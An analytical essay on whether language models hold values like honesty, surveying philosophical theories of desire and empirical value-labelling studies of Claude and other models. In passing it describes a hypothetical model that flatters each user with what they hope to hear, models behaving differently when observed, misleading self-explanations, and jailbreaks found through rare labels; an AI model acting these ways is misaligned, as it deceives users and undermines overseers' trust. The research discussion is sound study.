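Interpretationism can seem to make values depend on who is interpreting. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) addresses this worry by counting a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the "bit map", the complete item-by-item record, whether or not anybody ever finds that description. The website Geometry Matters illustrates the idea with six images by Tyler Millhouse, each 65 KB uncompressed and each with more random noise than the last. Compression reduces the first five to 1, 19, 30, 46 and 58 KB but leaves the noisiest at 65 KB.

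A simplified calculation shows how the criterion could apply to honesty. Suppose a researcher gives a model 1,000 questions, each with one true and one false answer in random order, and records whether the model chose A or B. The full record takes 1,000 bits. She could instead state the rule "it chooses the true answer" and list the exceptions. For n questions, of which the rule gets a share p wrong, the length of this description is roughly

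L = R + n·H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and R is the number of bits needed to state the rule. If the model breaks the rule 50 times, H(0.05) is about 0.286, and the description takes about 286 bits plus R. If it breaks the rule 500 times, H(0.5) is 1 and the rule saves nothing. Anyone who knows which answers are true can do the same calculation, so the saving isn't a matter of the researcher's taste.

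The same data can contain several real patterns, though. If users usually hoped for the true answer, "it chooses what the user hopes for" would save nearly as many bits. "It always chooses A" would save even more if it were true, although it would describe a surface regularity rather than a value. So Dennett's criterion separates patterns from noise but can't by itself separate values from habits. It also allows more than one grouping of the same values. The four-category and five-heading schemes for Claude's expressed values could both be real patterns, even though researchers chose the methods that produced them.

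Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, add a check on the observer. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man called Chuck befriends a volleyball he names Wilson. Keeling and Street imagine that Chuck's brother joins him and that each man separately predicts Wilson's behaviour from the thoughts and wishes he attributes to it. We have no reason to expect their predictions to agree, because nothing the ball does would correct them. A model's answers, however, can show that a prediction is wrong. If two researchers both predict that the model will praise the business plan, and it points out the loan instead, both have the same reason to change their minds. The check requires predictions that each researcher can verify, such as whether the answer mentions the loan. Agreement about the label "honesty" would be weaker evidence,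 since they may just share a habit of labelling.

### An internal state with the right role

Representationalists, including Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that an attitude is an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role, so a pattern in behaviour is not enough. To value honesty, a model might need a state that tracks whether a statement is true and something that makes it favour true statements because they are true. A model could seem perfectly honest without having either.

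Goldstein and Levinstein make a strong case that models represent things. Their main example is an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

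This result alone doesn't show that the model uses the information. The activations might contain only a record of the moves, from which a powerful enough probe could work out the board. Researchers therefore alter the activations that seem to encode a square's state, for example changing it from black to white, and check whether the model's output changes accordingly. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude from such studies that these internal states do affect what models produce. They also point out that training selects useful internal states, roughly as evolution does, and that the structure of models' colour representations mirrors the relations between colours.

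A system can represent the world without wanting anything from it, and Goldstein and Levinstein are more guarded about whether language models have dispositions to act. They mention a bargaining game in which ChatGPT-3 tended to make more generous offers after it had played the recipient. Coding agents are more impressive, because they split a large job into steps, test their work and revise the plan when something fails. But users set these agents' goals, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. The two philosophers also report Raphaël Millière's argument that current training methods produce shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt.

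They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat. If a slight change in the question produces very different behaviour, it is hard to see the answers as means to a single goal. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own desires, or a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people because it doesn't always say what it believes.

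If the reply about pleasing the user is right, the model would still have desires, but it would not be honest. Suppose it told one user that her plan was sound and another that the same plan was hopeless, because that was what each wanted to hear. It would have a stable desire to please users, but not the desire that the labels describe.

### Why looking inside is not enough

Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to have the easier task in the long run, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal states. Friedman and Duede are less optimistic. They argue that propositional and mechanistic interpretability both need evidence from behaviour in many different settings. Propositional interpretability tries to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to models, and mechanistic interpretability looks for the internal parts that produce a model's outputs.

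Their best example is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it. In Michael Bratman's sense, to accept a claim is to treat it as a sufficient basis for action, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent without believing it. A probe that detects which statements a model treats as true could easily respond to both attitudes. Researchers have to change the circumstances to tell them apart, because beliefs respond to evidence, while acceptance also varies with what is at stake. If the model calls the business plan unsound only because it is playing a strict auditor, it may call the same plan sound when helping the owner sell the company. A probe applied only to the auditor's answers might wrongly suggest that the model believes the plan is unsound.

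Friedman and Duede propose varying the model's training or standing instructions, the prompt, the tools available to the model, and how much of the earlier conversation it retains. A researcher could tell our model to be encouraging, have a rival investor ask about the plan, give the model a spreadsheet program, or delete the sentence about the user's job. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues doubted that someone who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would ever discover that flight exists.

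This is a good reason not to conclude from one probe that a model values honesty. Internal evidence can still be useful, and Friedman and Duede don't claim otherwise. Behavioural evidence has its own weaknesses, some of which they mention. A model may act differently when it detects that someone is observing it, and models often give misleading accounts of how they reached an answer.

### Quasi-desires

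David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, supplies a vocabulary for researchers who want to predict what a model will do without first settling which theory of desire is right. A system has a *quasi-desire* for something if an appropriate scheme of interpretation can read its behaviour as desiring that thing. Interpretationists would define desire itself in nearly the same way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term and leaves open whether quasi-desires are desires.

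By extension, a model has a quasi-value of honesty if its behaviour can be interpreted as valuing honesty. Two researchers could agree that it does and use this to predict its answers about business plans, even if only one of them thinks the model really values anything. Chalmers grants that quasi-desires are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map can have a quasi-desire to cover the whole flat. But calling something a quasi-value leaves open whether it is also a real value, so someone who says that models have *only* quasi-values needs a further argument.

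One objection is that the new term still gets its meaning from human behaviour. When we call a friend honest, we expect that she won't mislead us about her reasons and that she'll be as frank tomorrow as she was today. These traits may not occur together in a model, which might be frank about the loan and then give a false account of how it spotted the mistake. Readers can't tell from the prefix "quasi" which of the usual expectations still apply.

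The objection is right about the danger, but the term can still be useful. Anyone can check whether the loan appears in the model's answer without a theory of human minds. The borrowing from the human case comes at the next step, when someone expects a model that is honest about the loan to be honest about other things. Researchers can test each of those expectations separately. Chalmers also replies that a model can be interpreted if enough of its behaviour is consistent, even if it lacks quasi-desires in areas where its behaviour is erratic. How much of its behaviour is consistent for honesty, or for any other value, is an empirical question.

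### Weights, persona or conversation

So far "the model" has been the thing that might value honesty, but the phrase can mean the trained weights (the billions of numbers set during training), the persona that answers the user, or the particular conversation in which the answer appears.

One reason to doubt that the weights have values is that the same weights can produce text that expresses conflicting values. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes how a model trained only to continue text begins without a commitment to any particular set of beliefs. The text it receives narrows down the beliefs, desires and intentions of a hypothetical author. For example, the model produces scrupulous text after the opening of an auditor's report and lies after the opening of a swindler's letter.

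Murray Shanahan and colleagues described language models in 2023 as playing roles. On this view, a model simulates characters, which seem to have stable dispositions of their own, and further training makes the helpful assistant the character it usually plays. In *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, Shanahan (2024) later asked whether it could ever make sense to speak of consciousness in these "mere" simulacra.

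If the role-play view is right, a cluster of expressed values may describe a character, or even a mixture of characters, rather than the model. The average rate of honesty would fall if more users asked the model to play swindlers, just as the average rate of safety warnings depended on how many users asked for checklists. That average might describe neither the assistant nor the swindlers. Ye and colleagues partly avoided this problem by studying each model under a range of prompts, but as a result the factors they found describe combinations of model and prompt.

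Keeling and Street reply that a character can have a mind of its own. They begin with a case that seems to count against this view. Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons & Dragons, she as a ruthless queen and he as a bard. Callum can predict the queen's next move from her wish to keep order at court. But he can predict it equally well from what Roberta wants and how she understands her role, which also explains what happens when she steps out of character. The players' minds alone explain the game at least as well as the players' and characters' minds together, so there is no need to credit the queen with a mind.

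The same reasoning would deny the assistant a mind if the language model were like Roberta, with wishes of its own behind the performance. Keeling and Street argue that the model is not like her, because several copies of a model, or models of different sizes, may contribute to one conversation. They also cite early evidence from Marks and colleagues (2026) that outside dialogues between a user and an assistant, fully trained models behave much like models that have had only the first stage of training. If there is no unified mind behind the character, attributing beliefs and desires to the character gives the best predictions, and for an interpretationist that is enough for the character to have them. They present this as a plausible case that depends on interpretationism, and they take no position on whether characters are conscious.

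This is a good answer to the role-play view if the goal is prediction. A user who opens an ordinary chat application nearly always meets the assistant. If the assistant reliably points out errors in business plans, she can expect it to be honest about hers, whether or not the weights could also produce a swindler. But the prediction fails if a long conversation or a hostile prompt replaces the assistant with another character, so researchers need to know how often that happens.

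Their argument against a mind behind the character is weaker. Copies of the same weights share all their tendencies, just as copies of a program share its bugs, so running the model on several computers doesn't rule out a tendency in the weights. In the game, Roberta's sense of humour may affect how she plays the queen. Likewise, every character that one model plays might become evasive when a user is upset. A fact about the model would then explain this shared evasiveness, which no description of a single character could do.

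Researchers could look for this by having several models play the same set of characters. Let y be how often model m gives honest answers when it plays character c. They could then fit

y(m, c) = μ + a(m) + b(c) + e(m, c)

where μ is the overall average, a(m) is the model's contribution, b(c) is the character's, and e(m, c) is whatever depends on the particular combination. Large differences in b and small ones in a would suggest that honesty belongs mainly to characters. Large differences in a would suggest a tendency in the weights that survives a change of role.

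The remaining candidate is the single conversation. Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversation and its memory, not to the abstract model or any particular machine. Jonathan Birch, whose view Keeling and Street set out to answer, thinks that no such entity persists. Ten steps of one conversation may run in ten data centres, and only the written record continues. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* gives Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which also runs on machines around the world. Keeling and Street compare the character to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men take over in turn. They think the written record can provide enough continuity. If the assistant explains the mistake about the loan early and relies on that explanation later, it doesn't matter which machine produced each answer.

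If each conversation is a separate agent with its own values, then honesty across a million conversations is a similarity among a million agents rather than stability in one. To find out whether one of those agents has a stable value, a researcher would have to copy a conversation at some point and continue it in many different ways. Studies that collect finished conversations don't do this, so their clusters describe the population of agents, which may be what a developer wants to know about, but not what any one agent values.

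### What would count as evidence

The table applies each position to honesty.

| Position | What would support a value of honesty | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositionalism | The model tells users unwelcome truths in many kinds of task, in line with what it otherwise treats as true | It often asserts what it otherwise treats as false |
| Interpretationism | "It wants users to know the truth" predicts new answers better than rival hypotheses do | "It wants to please users" predicts them equally well or better |
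| Representationalism | An internal state tracks truth and helps to determine what the model asserts | Truthful answers occur without any such state |
| Chalmers's quasi-interpretivism | The same evidence as for interpretationism, but only for a quasi-value | The same evidence as for interpretationism |
| Role-play view | Honesty survives changes of character, which would suggest that it belongs to the model | Honesty comes and goes with the character |
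| Keeling and Street's realism about characters | The character's own wishes predict the conversation best | Facts about the user or the underlying model predict it equally well |

Experiments can settle many of these disputes. They can show whether the model stays honest when the user hopes for praise, whether honesty varies more with the character or with the weights, and whether an internal state that tracks truth affects the answers. People with different theories could accept all of these results.

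An interpretationist and a representationalist might disagree about whether a model has a value even if they agree on all the evidence. Suppose the hypothesis that a model wants to tell the truth predicted its answers almost perfectly in every setting, but a complete search of its activations found no state that played the role of that desire. The interpretationist would say that the model wants to tell the truth, the representationalist would deny it, and no further experiment on the model could show which of them was right.

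## What do studies that start from the model's own text find?

Testing any theory of desire requires a record of how models answer people. The largest such records come from bottom-up studies. Researchers have grouped the value labels in these records by meaning, by which labels appear in the same conversations, and by which values rise and fall together across models. The groups differ, partly because these methods measure different things.

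To see how the procedures work, suppose a user's brother has asked her for a loan for the third time, and she wants help saying no. Claude drafts a short, kind refusal and suggests that she offer to go through his budget with him.

### From 700,000 conversations to 3,307 labels

Huang and colleagues began with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans, all from one week in February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the model in 91% of them. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated how much judgment each conversation required, from 1 to 4. Asking for the capital of France is level 1, and debugging a function is level 2. Planning two weeks in Italy is level 3, because the answer depends on the traveller, and deciding whether to become a vegetarian is level 4. The researchers kept the 308,210 conversations (44%) at levels 3 and 4. People checked 90 of the filter's decisions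 to keep or drop a conversation and found 97.8% correct.

The request about the brother would pass this filter. A request to check the figures in a business plan might be excluded because arithmetic has a verifiable answer, even though a frank reply could be good evidence of honesty. The study's percentages therefore describe Claude's behaviour only in subjective conversations.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labelled the conversations. For each one, it wrote two or three sentences of reasoning and named the values Claude had expressed, in one to four words each, or answered "none". For the message to the brother, it might write "empathy, healthy boundaries, conciseness". The researchers show how this works on public conversations with another chatbot. In one, a user asked the chatbot to make the titles of plastic food decorations in an online shop short and clear, and the labelling model found helpfulness,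 efficiency, clarity and practical competence. At least two of those labels describe what the user had asked for.

To protect privacy, no one read the sampled conversations, and the researchers removed any label that occurred in only one or a few of them. The remaining 3,307 labels therefore cannot include a value that Claude expressed only once or twice in the sample.

### Grouping the labels by meaning

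The researchers decided in advance that the taxonomy would have four levels, with five groups at the top. A formula set the target for each level between:

nₗ / nₗ₋₁ = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L − 1))

Here nₗ is the number of groups at level l, n_base is the number of labels, n_top is the number of top groups, and L is the number of levels. With 3,307 labels, five top groups and four levels, the ratio is about 0.115, which gives targets of roughly 380, 44 and 5 groups. The finished taxonomy has 266, 26 and 5, presumably because a later step merges overlapping headings.

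At each level, the program embedded the labels and used k-means to group them into neighbourhoods. It then proposed broader headings for each neighbourhood, considering nearby labels outside it as well. A language model removed duplicate headings. The program assigned each label to the most suitable heading and renamed the heading to fit its new contents. The k-means groups were therefore only a starting point, and a label could end up outside its original group. Finally, the researchers reviewed every group by hand and rewrote unclear, wordy or inaccurate names.

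The label "empathy" from the message to the brother belongs to "Empathy and understanding", which is part of "Community and relationship bonds", which is part of "Social values". "Conciseness" falls under the epistemic values, which concern knowledge and reasoning.

| Top-level group | Share of all value labels | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Resourcefulness, economic growth |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Conciseness, foresight |
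| Social | 21.4% | Forgiveness, civil discourse |
| Protective | 13.9% | Anti-corruption, institutional transparency |
| Personal | 11.1% | Hope, patient autonomy |

More than half of the labels are practical or epistemic, and Schwartz's ten types barely cover either kind. Huang and colleagues still found an equivalent in their taxonomy for every value on Schwartz's and Rokeach's lists. Claude's text therefore seems to express the familiar human values plus many values related to doing intellectual work well.

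### What the human reviewers checked

The 98.8% agreement figure represents 79 of 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. Six reviewers first thought of the values they would have named, then judged whether the labelling model's list covered them and whether its reasoning read too much or too little into the text.

However, it is easier to accept a label than to come up with the same one. A reviewer who would have written "setting limits" for the message to the brother would surely accept "healthy boundaries", and might equally have accepted "self-respect". The study did not measure how often reviewers agreed with one another. So the check provides little evidence about whether a different reader would arrive at the same exact counts, and it did not cover the grouping.

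The reviewers also had trouble with text that Claude writes on someone else's behalf. If a user asks for a prayer, the labelling model may record "religious devotion". That value did shape the prayer, so it fits the study's definition, but Huang and colleagues doubt that one can say Claude holds it. They found it harder to tell whether a value was Claude's own in marketing copy than in fiction. Claude's draft to the brother has the same ambiguity, since the user will send it as her own.

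### A few common values and thousands of rare ones

The five most common labels for Claude's values are helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Claude averages four labels per conversation, so these five make up nearly a quarter of the total. The values that users stated are spread much more evenly, and the most common, authenticity, appears in only 3.8% of conversations. Huang and colleagues also list much more specific labels, such as "architectural clarity" and "filial piety".

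The five common labels are also among the hardest to interpret. An assistant that does almost any task competently will seem helpful, professional and clear, and reviewers struggled to distinguish this baseline from extra effort. The researchers considered removing the baseline but kept it because it is a large part of how Claude is designed to behave. The three labels that vary least across tasks are all among these five, and Huang and colleagues connect them with Schwartz's requirement that values hold across situations.

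In a second labelling run, the researchers counted only values that Claude stated outright. The prominent labels were then intellectual honesty (2.6%), harm prevention (0.9%) and epistemic humility (0.8%). The labels changed partly because the researchers had told the labelling model to ignore ordinary politeness and professionalism. Claude stated values more often when it resisted a user or reframed the user's concern, so disagreements are a good place to see how it explains its priorities, though they are a small part of the data.

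The rare labels "sexual exploitation", "dominance" and "amorality" led the researchers to possible jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. These labels mostly occurred in around 0.01% of conversations and clustered around particular tasks. A questionnaire built on Schwartz's types would not have revealed the possible jailbreaks.

### Which values go with which tasks

Raw counts would show "helpfulness" near the top for almost every task. To find out what is distinctive about a task, Huang and colleagues compared each count with the count they would expect if values and tasks were unrelated. The statistic is the adjusted Pearson residual:

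r = (O − E) / √(E(1 − p)(1 − q))

O is the number of times a value occurs in a task, E is the number expected by chance, p is the value's share of all labels, and q is the task's share. Suppose there are 100,000 labels, of which 1% are "healthy boundaries" and 2% come from relationship advice. We would expect 20 "healthy boundaries" labels in relationship advice by chance. If there are 100, the residual r is about 18. "Helpfulness" would have a residual near zero if it were as common in relationship advice as everywhere else.

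With 3,307 values to compare, some residuals will be large by chance, so the researchers ignored any below 4.33. Many were far higher. "Historical accuracy" had a residual of 24.55 for analysing controversial historical events, and "creative collaboration" had one of 20.73 for writing science fiction. Relationship advice was also associated with "healthy boundaries", and discussions of technology ethics with "human agency".

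A large residual can reflect a weak association, however, because the residual r equals √N times the ordinary correlation between the value and the task, where N is the number of labels in the table. In the invented example, "healthy boundaries" is five times as common in relationship advice as chance would predict, but the correlation is only about 0.06, and 95% of the labels in relationship advice are something else. If all of the roughly 1.2 million labels that Huang and colleagues had went into the table, the residual for historical accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.02. Such links are almost certainly not due to chance, but they explain little of the variation in the values Claude expresses.

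The value labels also vary in how informative they are. Anyone who analyses a historical controversy competently will express "historical accuracy", so that label adds little to a description of the task. "Healthy boundaries" is more informative, because the advice to the user with the brother could have favoured family loyalty instead. So is "intellectual humility", which Claude expressed disproportionately in philosophical discussions of AI consciousness, where it could have given a confident answer in either direction.

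### When Claude repeats the user's values

Huang and colleagues count a value as mirrored when the user and Claude both receive the same value label in a conversation. They drew a second sample of 1.5 million conversations and sorted the subjective ones by how Claude responded to the user's values. The mirroring rate was 20.1% when Claude supported the user, 15.3% when it reframed the user's concern, 9.2% when it resisted mildly and 1.2% when it resisted strongly. Some values were much more likely to be mirrored. In the main sample, Claude expressed professionalism in 69.1% of conversations where the user did, about three times its usual rate.

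When Claude expresses the same value as a user, the task often explains the match. For example, the tasks in which users most often expressed authenticity were marketing content, fiction and career materials. If someone asks for a cover letter that sounds authentic and Claude writes one, both the user and Claude are labeled as expressing authenticity. This does not show that Claude adopts whatever its users value. The researchers leave open whether the matching is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

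The drop to 1.2% is also less informative than it looks, because the labelling model applied the label "strong resistance" when Claude refused a request or actively promoted opposing values. Conversations where both sides expressed the same value would seldom qualify. The values Claude expressed instead of the user's are better evidence. When Claude strongly resisted users who appealed to "creative freedom", it most often expressed "ethical boundaries" or "harm prevention".

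### Why comparisons between models need controls

Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted users' values in 9.5% of its conversations, compared with 3.0% in the sample that was mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap may reflect how people used the models rather than a difference in character, since they used Opus for different work, especially academic papers and creative writing. When Huang and colleagues compared the models on creative writing alone, Opus strongly resisted in 7.9% of conversations and the other two in 9.4% and 10.5%. In software development, the figures were 0.0%, 0.7% and 0.3%.

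Opus resisted less than the other models in both matched tasks. Huang and colleagues conclude that Opus remains more "values-laden" after controlling for task. Its strong support in creative writing (58.7%, against 40.2% and 37.2%) fits that conclusion, but its resistance figures don't. Opus might still be stricter in other tasks, though the overall rate can't show this.

Anthropic's July 2026 study dealt with this problem from the start. The researchers sampled 309,815 subjective conversations, split equally across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, or about 5,000 for each pair of model and language. They had already merged the 3,307 labels by hand into 339 broader values. How far to merge is a choice. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* describes asking a language model to combine only very similar labels from nearly the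 same list, which left 2,940.

The AI news site The Decoder reports in *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* that Sonnet 4.6 did the labelling. The model could only mark each value on the list as present or absent. The list had come from Claude's own text, but a value that newer models had begun to express could be recorded only under a name already on the list.

The researchers then controlled for the conversation's task, its topic and the values the user expressed. The basic idea of such a control is to work with the difference between what happened and what the circumstances would lead one to expect:

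adjusted score = observed label − expected label

Suppose 60% of answers to requests like the one about the brother express warmth. A warm answer then gets an adjusted score of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and one that isn't warm gets −0.6. In a task where 95% of answers are warm, a warm answer gets only 0.05. This adjustment is meant to keep a model from scoring higher on warmth merely because more people asked it about family problems. The method can't adjust for influences that the three controls miss, which Anthropic says may include users' age, profession, tone and style.

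### Four axes

The researchers then compressed the 339 columns into four axes. The table also gives the languages in which Claude leaned furthest each way.

| Axis | Typical values at each end | Languages at the extremes |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to caution | Accommodation, adaptability / responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic / English |
| Warmth to rigor | Encouragement, positive framing / accuracy, transparency | Hindi and Arabic / English and Russian |
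| Depth to brevity | Nuance, critical thinking / brevity, compliance | English / Arabic |
| Candor to execution | Intellectual honesty, humility / results orientation, optimization | Dutch / Indonesian |

The message to the brother would probably lean towards warmth and brevity. If Claude had questioned whether the user could afford to keep helping him and explained the risks of lending to relatives, the answer would have leaned more towards caution and depth.

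Each axis depends mainly on a small set of values, while some 250 to 280 of the 339 contribute less than average. The ends also overlap, with transparency prominent at both the rigor and candor ends, and accommodation at both the deference and brevity ends. The names are therefore convenient summaries of the strongest contributors rather than four cleanly separate values.

Some axes also join values that aren't true opposites. The Decoder reports that answers with more deference tended to show less caution, and answers with more warmth tended to show less rigor. It also reports that depth and brevity could occur in the same conversation, as could candor and execution. An assistant can, for example, admit what it doesn't know and still finish the job.

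The four axes capture about 15% of the variation that remains after the controls. If all 339 values varied equally and independently, any four dimensions would capture only 4/339, or 1.2%, so there is a pattern in which values Claude expresses together. But the axes miss the other 85%, and two answers with identical positions on all four could still express quite different values. The axes are therefore much better for comparing large groups of conversations than for describing a single one.

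### How large the differences are

Anthropic measured each model's average position in standard deviations, which describe how widely individual conversations are spread. Sonnet 4.6 leaned 0.14 towards deference, 0.17 towards warmth and 0.14 towards brevity. Opus 4.7 leaned 0.24 towards caution and 0.23 towards depth. Opus 4.6 was closer to the middle, leaning 0.10 towards rigor, 0.09 towards deference and 0.08 towards brevity.

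The widest of these gaps, between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on deference and caution, is 0.38 standard deviations. If positions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time. A user could easily miss this difference in one answer. But with about 100,000 conversations per model, the random error in each average is only around 0.003 standard deviations, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

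Claude's position varied most between languages on warmth and rigor, and on candor and execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude showed warmth through polite language, humour and affirmation of people's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic suggests that it may have too little training data in some languages to instil consistent values, or that the texts available in a language may be of a particular kind, such as professional writing. Claude may also be following each language's conversational norms, so some of the variation could be desirable.

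The labelling model may also label the same behaviour differently in different languages. For example, it could label a conventionally polite Hindi phrase "warmth" even though a Hindi reader may not find it especially warm. The researchers tested for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages. If a translated answer gains the label "warmth" although its content hasn't changed, the labelling model or the translation is responsible. The Decoder reports that Anthropic doesn't rule out some remaining bias.

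Anthropic argues that because the axes agree with people's impressions of the models, they track "something real about how the models actually behave." Users had remarked that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models. Staff had described Opus 4.7 as comparatively transparent, honest and humble, and Opus 4.6 as brief. Anthropic had called Sonnet 4.6 warm in its launch announcement.

This is useful evidence that the axes are not statistical noise. The labelling model scored individual conversations, and meaningless scores would be unlikely to average out to the differences that users had noticed. But as The Decoder points out, Anthropic had itself described these profiles, so the match is not an independent check. The match is also imperfect. Opus 4.7 has the reputation for rigor, and Anthropic says that it leans furthest that way, but the scores suggest otherwise. Because the three samples are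 equal in size, their averages on an axis must add up to roughly zero. That puts Opus 4.7 at about 0.07 towards rigor, slightly behind Opus 4.6 at 0.10.

More importantly, people notice style as readily as values. Users can correctly observe that a model hedges without knowing whether it cares about accuracy or has picked up a habit. The agreement supports the claim that the models behave differently. That is enough for Anthropic's purpose, since the company says it is describing patterns in Claude's responses and not attributing values to Claude as an agent.

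### Asking many models to list their values

Both of those studies examined only Claude. Another approach compares many models and looks for values that are high in the same models. It comes from personality psychology, where the *lexical hypothesis* holds that people develop words for the differences between individuals that matter to them, so a researcher can start from a language's vocabulary instead of a theory.

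Biedma, Yi and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *Beyond Human Norms* (2024). Using a method called ValueLex, they asked more than 30 models directly about their values, for example by having them list the words that best represented their value systems. This produced 745 different value words. The researchers grouped the words by meaning and by how often the models listed them together, and arrived at three dimensions: competence, character and integrity. Competence covers the model's own abilities and its usefulness to users, and character has a social side and an idealistic side.

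Ye and colleagues raise three objections to ValueLex. First, direct questions invite flattering answers. Second, they found no close match in its 745 words for three of Schwartz's types: achievement, self-direction and hedonism. When they asked models for advice instead, the answers did express these values, for example by recommending that someone pursue joyful projects. Third, they argue that ValueLex lacked diverse subjects, because it varied settings such as the randomness of a model's output, which does little to change the values the model expresses.

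Their remaining objection, to the statistics, is that two words may appear in the same list because they commonly go together in writing, not because models that favour one value also favour the other. To test this, Ye and colleagues matched each ValueLex word to the nearest of Schwartz's types and calculated how often the types occurred together. The result mostly contradicted Schwartz's circle. But this test doesn't suit a method meant to discover whether models have a structure of their own, because a departure from the human pattern might reflect that structure. The general point about lists is stronger, since a model that writes "honesty, integrity, transparency" may just be producing a familiar sequence of words.

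Later researchers nevertheless turned ValueLex's dimensions into a scoring system. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) scores 33 models on them, as well as on Schwartz's types, moral foundations and a list of safety risks. Rokeach's survey had a similar history.

### Five factors from 693 combinations of model and prompt

Ye and colleagues based their method, the Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach, on advice rather than self-description. They collected text and value labels from four existing sources, including the ValueLex words and a set of safety-related answers. One language model broke the text into short statements that reflect a value, and another named the value behind each statement. This produced 1,183 different names. The researchers then removed near-duplicates, keeping the more frequent name of each pair, which left 123 values.

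They then had a language model write one question for each value, asking for advice and preferably posing a dilemma. For helpfulness, the question might be about a chance to help others at great personal sacrifice. Each of the 33 models answered all 123 questions under 21 different prompts. One prompt was the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, and each of the others was an instruction to desire something, such as an exciting life or obedience to all rules. Counting each pairing of model and prompt as a subject gives 693 subjects and about 85,000 answers. Another model, which had matched psychologists' judgments about 90% of the time in earlier tests, scored how far the statements in each answer supported or opposed each value.

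Under this procedure, the scoring model would compare each statement in the message to the brother with all 123 values, instead of simply giving the message three labels. It might find support for prudence and opposition to giving. The number of values found in a text evidently depends a great deal on the method. In 512 real conversations of value-laden kinds, Ye and colleagues found an average of 47.6 of their values per conversation, while Huang and colleagues' labelling model, which had to name the values itself, found 4.0 for Claude.

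The last step was principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of columns that account for most of the differences between subjects. The gain from each extra component levelled off at the fifth or sixth, and the researchers kept five. They also dropped values that did not fit clearly into one component.

| Factor | Values with the highest loadings | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
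| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.957 |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | 0.919 |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | 0.842 |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | 0.761 |
| Rationality | Objectivity, evidence-based reasoning, logic | 0.722 |

Cronbach's alpha measures reliability in the sense of how consistently the values within a factor vary together. Psychologists usually ask for at least 0.7, so all five factors pass. For k values on a common scale with an average correlation of r̄, the formula is:

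α = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄)

Alpha rises with the number of values even if the average correlation, r̄, stays the same. Social responsibility contains more than 40 values and rationality only four. The formula implies an average correlation of about 0.34 within social responsibility and 0.39 within rationality. So the values in rationality, which has the lowest alpha, correlate at least as strongly as those in social responsibility, which has the highest, and the ranking in the table mostly reflects how many values each factor contains. A high alpha also can't show whether "equity" and "equality" vary together in the models or whether the scoring model treats the two words alike.

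Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality were positively correlated with one another, and all three were negatively correlated with risk-taking. Some of the factors corresponded to Schwartz's human values. Risk-taking correlated negatively with security (−0.78), and self-competence correlated positively with achievement (0.66). Rationality had no counterpart, as its highest correlation with any of Schwartz's ten value types was 0.47, with universalism. Ye and colleagues also report that their factors fit the data better than Schwartz's values do and better predict which models are safer.

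Ye and colleagues take the result for rationality as a sign that models' values diverge from human ones. A simpler explanation is that Schwartz's list has no type for respecting evidence, so there was nothing for rationality to correlate with. Huang and colleagues also found a large group of epistemic values, and one of Anthropic's axes ends in accuracy and rigor. Claude may express these values because of the work people bring to it, but that explanation is weaker for Ye and colleagues' data, which came from requests for advice. An interest in evidence and sound reasoning is probably the clearest example of something these studies found that the usual human lists would have missed.

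### Why warmth and accuracy oppose each other in only one study

Warmth and accuracy are at opposite ends of one of Anthropic's axes. In Ye and colleagues' results, empathy and accuracy belong to the same factor, social responsibility, along with honesty and transparency. The slight difference between warmth and empathy probably explains less of this disagreement than the difference in what the researchers compared.

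Anthropic compared conversations. Its three models differed only slightly, so the axes mainly describe what Claude expresses less of in an answer when it expresses more of something else. Ye and colleagues compared whole subjects, each a model under a particular prompt. Values can trade off within every model and still go together across models. In this invented example, each of two models has two conversations, scored for warmth and accuracy:

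| | Warmth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, conversation 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Model A, conversation 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Model B, conversation 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Model B, conversation 2 | 0 | 4 |

Within each model, the warmer conversation is the less accurate one. But model A averages 6 on both values and model B averages 2 on both, so the warmer model is also the more accurate one. Covariance, which is positive when two quantities rise together and negative when one falls as the other rises, separates into these two parts:

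total covariance = average covariance within models + covariance between the models' averages

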